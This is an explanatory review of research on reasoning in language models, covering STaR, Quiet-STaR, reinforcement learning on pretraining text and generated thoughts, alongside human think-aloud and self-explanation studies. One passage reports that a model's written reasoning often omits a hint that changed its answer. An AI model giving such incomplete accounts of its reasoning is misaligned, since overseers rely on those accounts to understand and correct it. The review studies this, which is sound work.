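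The researchers also looked for the habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Checking and backtracking were infrequent even there. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen when it was trained on 8.3 million tokens of selected passages that contained the habits. Training on passages without them brought little improvement. A larger Qwen model had rewritten all the training passages as questions, thoughts and answers, and may have made the habits more explicit than in the originals. Still, the result suggests that human text contains these habits, but too rarely for some models to learn them.

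Developers have since added such text deliberately. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started the responses of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". They left its weights unchanged. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Longer responses do not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long that scored below 42%.

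Olmo 3's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, included machine-written reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". To test whether this caused the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated mid-training. Responses that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit. In another run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step" (17% versus 15%).

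This is the strongest evidence that a prompt can work by selecting a kind of text, whatever its words mean. But much of the text it selected came from other models, so the result does not show that human writing contains enough reasoning. The effect also depends on the model, since none of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Selection can also go wrong. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models checked themselves too much on factual questions and too little on sums in unusual number bases.

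Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. On mathematics problems, Olmo 3 used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Of 14 models that began without the word, 13 adopted it after training on reasoning traces. It stayed almost absent in 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that began without it, although accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 points. A model can check its work without writing "wait", so these findings tell us more about the origin of the word than about the origin of the habit.

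### Steps that need not match anyone's thinking

Those 17 runs also show that models can improve greatly without writing "wait", one of the most recognisable signs of human hesitation. In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write the word about 7.5 times per thousand tokens, then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar change in Qwen, which stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another.

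Some models backtrack without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in hidden states, where researchers can read off its preferred answer after each step. In 32% of cases, it settled on one answer and later changed to another. In 72% of those cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, though backtracking may not have caused the improvement. The model had no human-written steps to copy, so this kind of search can arise because it is useful.

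Written reflection may also help more by improving a model's first attempt than by correcting it. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has. Training on text that includes reflection still makes the model's first attempt more accurate.

Human wording in a model's reasoning can still serve its usual function. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into Olmo 3's solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of correct passages, so the word was a real but fallible sign that the model had detected a problem.

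### Does pretraining imitate writers or their writing?

Pretraining trains a model to imitate text, so it directly teaches how people worked only where they wrote that down, as they often do for school algebra and computer code. From many such examples, a model can learn a procedure and apply it to new numbers. People write down much less of how they search for a difficult proof, so the argument that finished text leaves out the reasoning is most convincing there.

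Even a good imitation of written working is weak evidence of how the model computed it. A model can predict the "8" in the proof by a different method from the writer's, and it can write the four missing steps without having discovered them as the writer did. The comparison is harder still for newer models, because some of the reasoning they learn to imitate came from other models whose way of reasoning had already been changed by reinforcement learning.

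## Generating the missing reasoning during pretraining

If published text leaves out some of the reasoning behind it, a model might write the missing part itself and learn from it. Researchers have tried this in two ways since 2022. Some have the model write a thought before it sees the next piece of text, and reward thoughts that make that text easier to predict. Others show a model the text, ask it what reasoning could have led to it, and add the reply to the training data.

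### A sum over unwritten thoughts

Both approaches treat the reasoning as a hidden variable, something that shapes the data but does not appear in it. If z is the unwritten thought, the probability of a text is

p(text) = Σ p(z) × p(text | z)

where the sum runs over every possible thought. Nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible thoughts of 100 tokens, and the network would have to run on each one to find how well it predicts the text.

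Sampling thoughts at random gives an estimate of the sum but does not improve the model. Suppose a textbook states that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd. If one thought in a thousand derives the result and raises the probability of "8" to 0.9, while the others leave it at 0.25, the average probability of "8" is still about 0.25. If training made half of the model's thoughts derive the result, the average would rise to 0.575.

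Reinforcement learning can produce that shift. The model samples several thoughts, and training strengthens those that gave the real text a higher probability. The reward is often a log-probability, because for thoughts sampled from p(z)

average of log p(text | z) ≤ log p(text)

so raising the average reward raises a lower limit on the quantity that nobody can compute.

The other approach is to read the text first and sample only thoughts that could plausibly have led to it. Computing the exact probabilities, p(z | text), requires the same impossible sum, so researchers approximate them with a model, q(z | text).

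### Keeping thoughts that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with questions that have known answers. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that led to right answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for a new rationale. They keep those that reach the answer, but delete the hint.
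4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the result in the next round.

Throwing away wrong attempts is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hints let the model sample thoughts that fit an answer it could not have found without them.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, it scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. The comparison does not equalise computation, because STaR generates new rationales in every round. Without hints, and without worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts, STaR scored 60.9% on CommonsenseQA, barely better than fine-tuning on answers alone.

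The filter checks only the answer, so it lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Some rationales merely stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to get more right answers, they also got more right answers from bad reasoning, and the model's scratchpads for addition gradually became meaningless.

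### A thought after every token

Ordinary text has no answer key, but it does have a next word. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, used the words that follow as the check. They continued training Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and did three things at every token:

1. The model writes several short thoughts, each between two special markers. A modified attention pattern lets it write the thoughts for all positions at the same time.
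2. A small added network chooses a weight w and mixes the model's scores for each possible next token: w × (scores with the thought) + (1 − w) × (scores without it). Early in training, when the thoughts are useless, a low w limits the damage.
3. Each thought earns a reward according to how probable it made the next few real tokens, compared with the average for all thoughts at that position. Training strengthens the thoughts that beat the average.

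The table shows accuracy in per cent on questions that the model answered with no worked examples, no task-specific training and no visible steps.

| Further training of Mistral 7B | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Quiet-STaR on general web text | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues had found that adding pause tokens with no content during fine-tuning lowered GSM8K scores. The thoughts also seemed to help when the model wrote visible steps. A vote over eight written solutions was right 47.7% of the time with thoughts and 40.6% without them, although the test had only 128 problems.

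Most tokens hardly benefited, and the improvement was concentrated on those that were hard to predict. In one example that Zelikman and colleagues inspected, these included the name of a theorem and the start of the next step in a proof. A writer is most likely to have left something out at these points. The researchers also connect the pattern with the locality view, since many of the generated thoughts recall a relevant fact.

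*Quiet-STaR* notes that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thoughts, because it would already give every continuation the right probability. Real models are imperfect, and thoughts give them more computation as well as more text. A model trained on the same web pages without thoughts predicted difficult tokens less well, but it also used far less computation per token. *Quiet-STaR* lists the extra computation as a limitation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove it by training in stages of increasing difficulty, then using reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction. Deng and colleagues similarly removed the written steps from multiplication gradually.

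### Inferring thoughts from finished text

Ruan and colleagues describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They divided mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences, then gave GPT-4o mini each chunk with the text before it and had it write out the unstated background knowledge and reasoning.

They then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They put the thought before its chunk half the time, so that the model learned to use thoughts to predict text, and after it the other half, so that the model learned to infer thoughts from text. The original text contained 480 million tokens, and training ran for 8 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

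| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different text | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Text rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated text | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts paired with their own text | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| The same, with thought markers blocked in the test | 20.3 | 23.0 |

Training on the thoughts improved the model more than training on new web pages did. Separating the thoughts from their pages removed very little of the benefit on MATH, which suggests that they don't work mainly by filling gaps in a particular page. Pairing thoughts with their pages seems to matter much more on GSM8K, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using the special markers that had surrounded thoughts in training. The markers may cue a kind of text, as "Okay" did for Olmo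 3. But blocking them also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In a second experiment, the model supplied most of the thoughts itself. GPT-4o mini's thoughts for 240 million tokens of text got it started. The later rounds all used one separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens. In each round, the current model read this text and sampled four thoughts for each chunk. The researchers kept one of the four, choosing at random in proportion to

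weight = p(z) × p(text | z) / q(z | text)

The weight is low for a thought that just repeats the text. Suppose such a thought predicts the text with certainty, but the model would write the thought only 0.1% of the time without seeing the text and 50% of the time after seeing it. Its weight is 0.001 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.002. A real derivation might predict the text with probability 0.9, and the model might write the derivation 1% of the time without seeing the text and 10% of the time after seeing it. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.09, so the procedure would choose it 45 times as often.

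In each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the text and chosen thoughts, then used it to write better thoughts for the same text. MATH accuracy rose for three rounds, and a further round helped when they also fine-tuned the models on MATH. The models beat one trained on the original text alone for the same number of tokens, but that comparison doesn't count the compute used to write four thoughts per chunk. Prompted accuracy on GSM8K fell over the rounds, though it stayed above that of models trained on the original text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at handling ordinary language.

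### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Two methods from 2025 return to generating a thought before the prediction, with much longer thoughts than Quiet-STaR's. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) has a model reason at length about what comes next and then predict it. The model receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise.

Despite its name, "Reinforcement Pre-Training" started from a finished reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek R1's output. The model was trained only on the tokens that were hard for a small model to predict in 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. On the hardest test tokens, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After it learned how to reason about the next token, it was right 23.8%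 of the time with reasoning, only about three points better than the original model's direct predictions.

The training also raised the model's score on 200 hard questions from 51.2% to 56.3%. A control model trained on the same text by ordinary prediction fell to 10.7%. Comparison with this control exaggerates the method's benefit, because ordinary training on short printed solutions probably made the control less likely to reason at length. Comparison with the original model is fairer, but that model received no extra computation.

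Another weakness of exact matching, raised in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), is that a passage can have many valid continuations, so matching the next token is only a proxy for correctness. For example, "steps" and "examples" are equally valid after "we can go over some". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the whole next segment of text as the target instead of one token.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

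reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model that predicts the next token without writing a thought first. A thought that raises the probability of the next token from 0.25 to 0.9 gets a reward of log 3.6, or about 1.28, even if the model would not have picked that token. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. For each document, the researchers chose one token at random and sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens.

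They also ran the best test of whether the gain remains when computation is equal. The table shows Qwen3 1.7B's average percentage score on mathematics and science tests after training on the same collection of reasoning text.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 |
| Ordinary prediction, 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Ordinary prediction, 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

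The training runs in the last two rows used the same amount of computation, so generating thoughts helped more than training on 35 times as much ordinary text. RLP also reached 42.1% when trained on general web pages instead of the reasoning collection. In a comparison at equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and Dong and colleagues' method averaged 35.7%.

Later training removed much of RLP's advantage in a larger model. RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After both versions received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the averages were 65.3% without RLP and 68.1% with it. Much of what the model learned from RLP was therefore something it would normally learn in later training.

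### Adding thoughts to the data in advance

Generating the thoughts once and then training in the ordinary way is simpler. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at the largest scale in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from random weights on 100 billion tokens each, one on documents alone and the other on documents followed by Qwen3-8B's simulation of an expert's thoughts about them. Because the thoughts used up part of the token budget, the second model was trained on only about a third as many documents.

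The model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the model trained without them. The gap widened after both models were fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, when they scored 82.4% and 33.8% on MATH-500. In a separate test with 10 billion tokens of original text, the gains soon became small for a model trained on the text four times, while a model trained on it once with thoughts kept improving.

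Comparing models trained on equal numbers of tokens leaves out the computation used to write the thoughts, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Training one of the models takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours if the same chips run at 40% of full speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that thoughts cut the training tokens needed for a given performance by a factor of three. For a single model, the computation used to write the thoughts would cancel out most of that saving, although other models can reuse them.

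This experiment is also a limited test of missing reasoning because each thought comes after its document. The model reads from left to right, so the thought cannot help it predict the document's words. The gain must come from learning to write the thoughts, or from what the model learns about the subject by doing so. Documents that involved advanced reasoning also received about 50% more thought tokens than those that involved none, which shifted the training towards harder material.

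*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) splits each document into equal pieces. At every split, it inserts a model's explanation of how the next piece follows from the text before it. The explanations averaged 424 tokens. Models trained on these documents predicted new documents better than models trained on rephrased text. According to the paper, Ruan and colleagues had not found this improvement on mathematical web pages.

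In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use a strong model to insert thoughts into text for a late stage of pretraining. A smaller model trains on this text and is then trained with reinforcement learning to write its own thoughts, which a judge model rewards for usefulness. *REER-PT* (2026) also adds reverse-engineered reasoning to pretraining data, using perplexity as a guide.

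### Learning from the text or from a teacher

When a stronger model writes the thoughts, a student may be learning that model's skills. This is distillation, and it could work just as well if the original text had left out no reasoning. The table shows the source of the thoughts in each experiment and what the main control kept equal.

| Method | Who wrote the thoughts | What the control kept equal |
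|---|---|---|
| STaR | The model itself, after ten examples | Questions |
| Quiet-STaR | The model itself | Text |
| Inferred thoughts, first experiment | GPT-4o mini | Training tokens |
| Inferred thoughts, later rounds | The model itself, after a start from GPT-4o mini | Training tokens |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | The model itself, already a reasoning model | Text |
| RLP | The model itself | Computation |
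| Thinking-augmented pretraining | Qwen3-8B | Training tokens |

Distillation probably explains a good part of the largest gains. Qwen3-8B had received far more training than the model that learned from its thoughts, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* raises the same concern about its own generator. But a better teacher does not always give better results. When Wang and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its MATH-500 score to 75.5%, compared with 72.0% for thoughts from a related 7-billion-parameter model.

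Distillation from another model cannot explain the gains from RLP and Quiet-STaR, because those models generated their own thoughts. It also cannot easily explain why TinyLlama kept improving after GPT-4o mini was no longer used. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained the model on a series of new text collections and found that thoughts from its latest version worked better than thoughts from earlier ones. All these models had already learned from large amounts of human text, and perhaps some machine-written reasoning, so they did not develop reasoning from scratch.

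### Do the thoughts match the writer's?

None of these methods checks a thought against what the writer was thinking. Reinforcement learning rewards any thought that helps the model predict the text, and many different thoughts can help equally well.

Some useful thoughts are not reasoning. In one example from *Quiet-STaR*, a web page described the first half of a proof as the part that tends to be "trickiest" for students. Just before that word, the model generated a fragment about the first half being "more difficult", which helped because it nearly paraphrased what followed. A model trained by Dong and colleagues listed common phrases that might come after "we can go over some", which is a way to guess the next word without working out why the writer chose it.

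Generated thoughts can also look more human than the evidence warrants. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) prompts a model to generate the knowledge and reasoning steps that an author left out. The prompt also suggests phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?", so the hesitation in the resulting text comes from the prompt and isn't evidence that the author hesitated.

The closest test of accuracy comes from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), in which people recorded their thoughts while using a chatbot and three leading models tried to infer those thoughts from the conversation. A judge model rated the match from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for people's reasons for sending a message and 2.54 for their reactions to a reply. Models may do better with mathematics, because a proof constrains its author's reasoning more tightly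 than a chat message does. But the low scores are a good reason not to treat a plausible reconstruction as a record of someone's thinking.

The success of these methods supports the omission argument less than it first appears to. RLP's result at equal computation is good evidence that ordinary prediction leaves something useful unlearned, and that models can learn it by generating their own thoughts. But the same would happen if the text were complete and the model needed more computation, or smaller steps, to learn from it. A more direct test would compare a model trained on papers and their authors' real notes and failed attempts with one trained on the same papers and generated thoughts of equal length.

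## Thinking aloud and self-explanation in people

People can also work out something new without receiving any new information. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head starts with the two numbers and the times tables and ends with a product they did not know. Psychologists have studied two activities that resemble a model's written steps. In think-aloud experiments, people merely say what they are thinking as they solve a problem, which has almost no effect on their accuracy. In self-explanation experiments, students explain study material to themselves, which usually helps them learn more.

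### Voicing thoughts

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) asked when psychologists can treat what people say about their thinking as evidence. They assumed that people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, which holds about four familiar items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might report the 3 carried from 7 × 5, then the first product, 315, and finally 765. Adding 3 and 4 takes a single act of recall, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

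They distinguished three levels of verbalisation and predicted that only the third would change the course of a person's thinking.

| Level | What the person does | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words or numbers that are already in mind in verbal form | None |
| 2 | Puts into words something held in another form, such as an image | Perhaps slower, but otherwise none |
| 3 | Selects, describes or explains thoughts, which means attending to things they might otherwise ignore | Thinking takes a different course |

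Ericsson and Simon give an example of thinking aloud in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998). A person multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments come from working out 6 × 24 = 144 and 30 × 24 = 720, which add up to 864.

Transcripts of people doing arithmetic aloud look much like a model's scratchpad, but the spoken steps serve a different function. The speaker has each number in mind before saying it and could have used it in the next step without speaking. A standard transformer that computes an intermediate result, such as 144, in its upper layers can return it to the first layer only by writing it.

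Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same tasks silently. Thinking aloud had almost no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts, however, did better than people who worked silently. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

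The silent groups in these studies could still think in steps, so the comparison differs from one between a model that writes steps and a model that answers directly. Making people respond before they had time for any intermediate results would be a closer equivalent of a direct answer. Even so, the near-zero correlation marks a real difference, because people seem to benefit from steps without voicing them, while most language models have to write them.

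One exception is *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010), which found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Speaking may have helped them keep track of partial results. An average over many studies can hide a few tasks on which speaking helps or harms performance.

A model's reasoning steps are more like writing on paper than speech, because they stay available, at least while they remain in the model's input. Ericsson and Simon note that many scientists consider writing the most effective way to develop their thinking, since they can criticise and refine what they have written.

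People's reports of their own reasoning can be as misleading as a model's. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people afterwards why they had acted as they did. The participants were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced them. Ericsson and Simon argue that the participants had to guess because they had never attended to the information they were asked for. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in what people say during a task, but warn that even this often leaves out much of the process. Similarly, a model's reasoning steps often omit a hint that changed its answer.

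### When words get in the way

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments suggesting that putting things into words can make people do worse at a task. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face they had seen were then worse at recognising it than people who had not. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. The effect did not occur when people had to remember a spoken statement, which is already in words.

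Schooler and other colleagues later reported similar harm on insight problems, in which the answer tends to come suddenly once a person sees the problem in a new way. One such puzzle asks how a man can legally marry twenty women in one town, with no divorces or deaths. The answer is that he is the clergyman who performs the weddings. Speaking did not have the same effect on logical problems, which people can solve one step at a time.

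Ericsson (2002) replied that researchers in overshadowing experiments tell people what to describe, so the experiments do not test free thinking aloud. This reply works well for the face experiments, because describing someone's nose and eyes is Level 3 verbalisation. The results on insight problems challenge his position more directly, since researchers have reported harm even when people simply voiced their thoughts as they worked.

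### The self-explanation effect

Research on self-explanation began with students who explained things to themselves without being told to. In 1989, Chi and colleagues had eight college students study worked examples in physics. The four who later solved problems best averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. The study could not show that explaining caused the better scores, because it had so few students and did not control who explained.

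In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked fourteen eighth graders to read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system and explain what each one meant. A comparison group of ten, with similar scores on a standard achievement test, read the same text twice without prompts.

| | Prompted to explain | Read twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, all questions | 32 points | 22 points |
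| Average gain, harder questions | 22.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Students who reached the fully correct model of circulation | 8 of 14 | 2 of 9 |
| Average study time | 2 h 5 min | 1 h 6 min |

The count of 2 of 9 leaves out one student who already had the correct model before reading.

The second reading was supposed to make study time roughly equal, but the prompted students still spent almost twice as long on the text. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of explaining from the effect of extra time. The prompted students also had to state the function of a part of the system at 22 points in the text, and many of the hardest questions depended on such functions. Some of their advantage may have come from knowing what to look for.

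In the prompted group, the four students who explained the most gave an average of 87 explanations, and all of them reached the correct model. Four who explained little averaged 29, and only one of them reached it. This suggests that explaining more helped, although the students who explained more may have differed in other ways.

Later experiments give much stronger evidence for the general effect. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, prompts to self-explain improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student would do better than about 71% of unprompted students.

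The benefit varied with the task and the prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists Bisra and colleagues' average effects as 0.79 for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples, the setting in which Chi and colleagues first noticed the effect. The average was 0.68 for prompts that asked students for an explanation and 0.42 for prompts that asked them to justify something.

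### Filling gaps and repairing mistakes

Chi and colleagues argue that explaining helps partly because textbooks leave much out. Their text described 22 parts of the circulatory system but gave the function of only 11. For example, it included the fact that the septum divides the heart into two sides. One student added that this keeps the blood from getting "mixed up", which was not in the text. The student needed this idea to answer a question about why a hole in the septum makes oxygen delivery less efficient. The high explainers worked out an average of 10.5 of the 11 unstated functions, and the low explainers worked out 7.8.

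In physics, the gaps concern what to do next. Chi and colleagues report that the textbook in the 1989 study gave only 50–60% of the rules that students needed for the problems. VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, built a computer program called Cascade to account for the results. Cascade gains new rules when its existing rules are not enough to explain an example.

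About 41% of the explanations in the 1994 study connected a sentence with an earlier one, and about 30% connected it with something the student already knew. High explainers averaged 17 connections between different topics, compared with three for low explainers. This resembles the locality view of model reasoning, in which steps join facts that appear separately in training text.

Explaining can also expose a mistake in what a student already believes. One boy thought blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the left side of the heart, he remarked that it had to go back to the heart first. Chi and colleagues think students correct such mistakes best a piece at a time, because a student who explains a whole theory at once can keep the old one alongside the new one.

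About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, but these errors did not seem to harm learning. The next sentences in the textbook often gave students a chance to notice the error. A model solving a problem on its own has no such text to correct it, so a wrong step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. Because the students were also learning from a book, self-explanation is not a pure example of gaining without new information, though the control group had the same book.

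### Does the benefit last?

The students in the 1994 study took their final test at least a week after reading the text, but they could look back at it while answering. High explainers looked back for an average of two of the 54 questions and low explainers for 11, which suggests that the high explainers remembered more.

Evidence from mathematics is weaker. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on immediate tests but much more limited evidence that students retained them. According to *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a growing number of studies have found that prompts to explain improve some aspects of learning and reduce others.

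Even a modest lasting effect on people would distinguish self-explanation from a model's chain of thought. When a model writes that blood returns to the heart, its weights stay the same, and the sentence stops affecting its output once it is no longer in the input. To make the effect last, developers have to train the model on what it wrote, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. That procedure resembles self-explanation more than a single chain of thought does, because it changes how the model handles later questions.

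### Learning by thinking

Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, treats human explanation and models' written steps as cases of learning by thinking, which is learning without new observations. Such learning seems paradoxical because the learner has only what was already in the mind.

Lombrozo argues that the same information can be easier or harder to use, depending on its form. For example, it is easier to see that 48 is even than that XLVIII is. Someone may also know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but still drive there because they haven't combined the two facts. In a similar example Lombrozo gives of a language model, GPT-4 first wrote that 420 is not 60% of 700, then calculated 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected its answer.

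This also explains why a learner does not work everything out in advance. Any set of beliefs has endless consequences, and nobody knows which will matter later. Lombrozo predicts that artificial systems will differ more from people in this respect as they overcome human limits on memory and time. Recent models are increasingly able to answer without writing steps, which is consistent with that prediction.

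Lombrozo describes a problem that people and models share, but accepts that the mechanisms behind their solutions surely differ. For models, she cites the locality result of Prystawski and colleagues. Her account also covers human activities that need not involve words, such as picturing how a set of gears will turn.

### Tasks where deliberation harms people

If people and models share some weaknesses, reasoning steps might harm models on the same tasks where deliberation harms people. Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks from psychology. The table shows GPT-4o's results as percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, which gives the number of passes through a list that the model needed to learn it.

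| Task | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits the pattern of 15 examples | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Recognise a face among five similar ones | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Learn labels that follow a rule with exceptions (passes) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spot a logical inconsistency | 53.2 | 93.9 |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38 | 40 |
| Choose the best of four apartments, when two are close | 47 | 45 |

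Reasoning steps hurt performance on the first three tasks. They lowered the average face-recognition score of all six models tested, though one model's drop could have been chance. On the string task, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with or without steps. Liu and colleagues report a drop of up to 36.3 points on that task, but that figure compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The 23.1-point drop for GPT-4o is better evidence because it compares the same model with and without steps.

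The third task shows most clearly why reasoning steps hurt performance. The model had to label ten vehicles and received feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the license plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it soon labelled all ten correctly. When it wrote out steps first, it kept relying on the feature and still got only about eight right after 15 passes. People who have to explain such labels make a similar mistake. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match license plates, writing out steps no longer hurt performance, so the harm came from the approach the models chose rather than from the writing itself.

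The other three tasks gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues suggest reasons for each:

- **Logic:** the people in the original study had no training in formal logic, whereas models have seen many logic problems. Steps helped GPT-4o greatly but slightly lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus.
- **Cups:** people do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Models probably have no comparable sense of movement to fall back on, and steps made no significant difference.
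- **Apartments:** people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. Models had all the statements in the prompt, and steps helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every level of difficulty.

These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also account for the differences. For example, a model that had to remember the apartments might do worse with reasoning steps, as people do.

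To check whether psychology had helped identify tasks where chain-of-thought prompting reduces performance, "Mind Your Step (by Step)" compares its 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' research. In 100,000 random samples of 50 earlier results, none had as large an average drop in performance. The test overstates the certainty because the 50 new results come from only six tasks and are not independent. Still, three large failures in six tasks is a high rate for a method that usually helps or makes little difference.

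### The cost of thinking

Other research compares how much effort people and models spend. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought predicts how long people take, both on individual problems and across types of problem. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the correlations as 0.34 to 0.89 across seven tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic.

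*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares human response time with the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The link between the two remained highly significant after the effect of question length was removed from both. Question length could otherwise have explained the link, because longer questions take people longer to read and also lead models to write more. Its correlation with human response time was strong, at 0.67.

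*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* cautions that a correlation across problems still does not show that people and models solve them in the same way. A puzzle with more parts will take almost any solver longer.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares different attempts at the same problem and finds that people spent longer on attempts that succeeded, while models wrote more on attempts that failed. A person who gets a hard problem wrong may have given up early, whereas a model tends to keep writing. This is consistent with the earlier correlations, since both can still take longer on harder problems, but it is evidence against the idea that people and models manage their effort in the same way.

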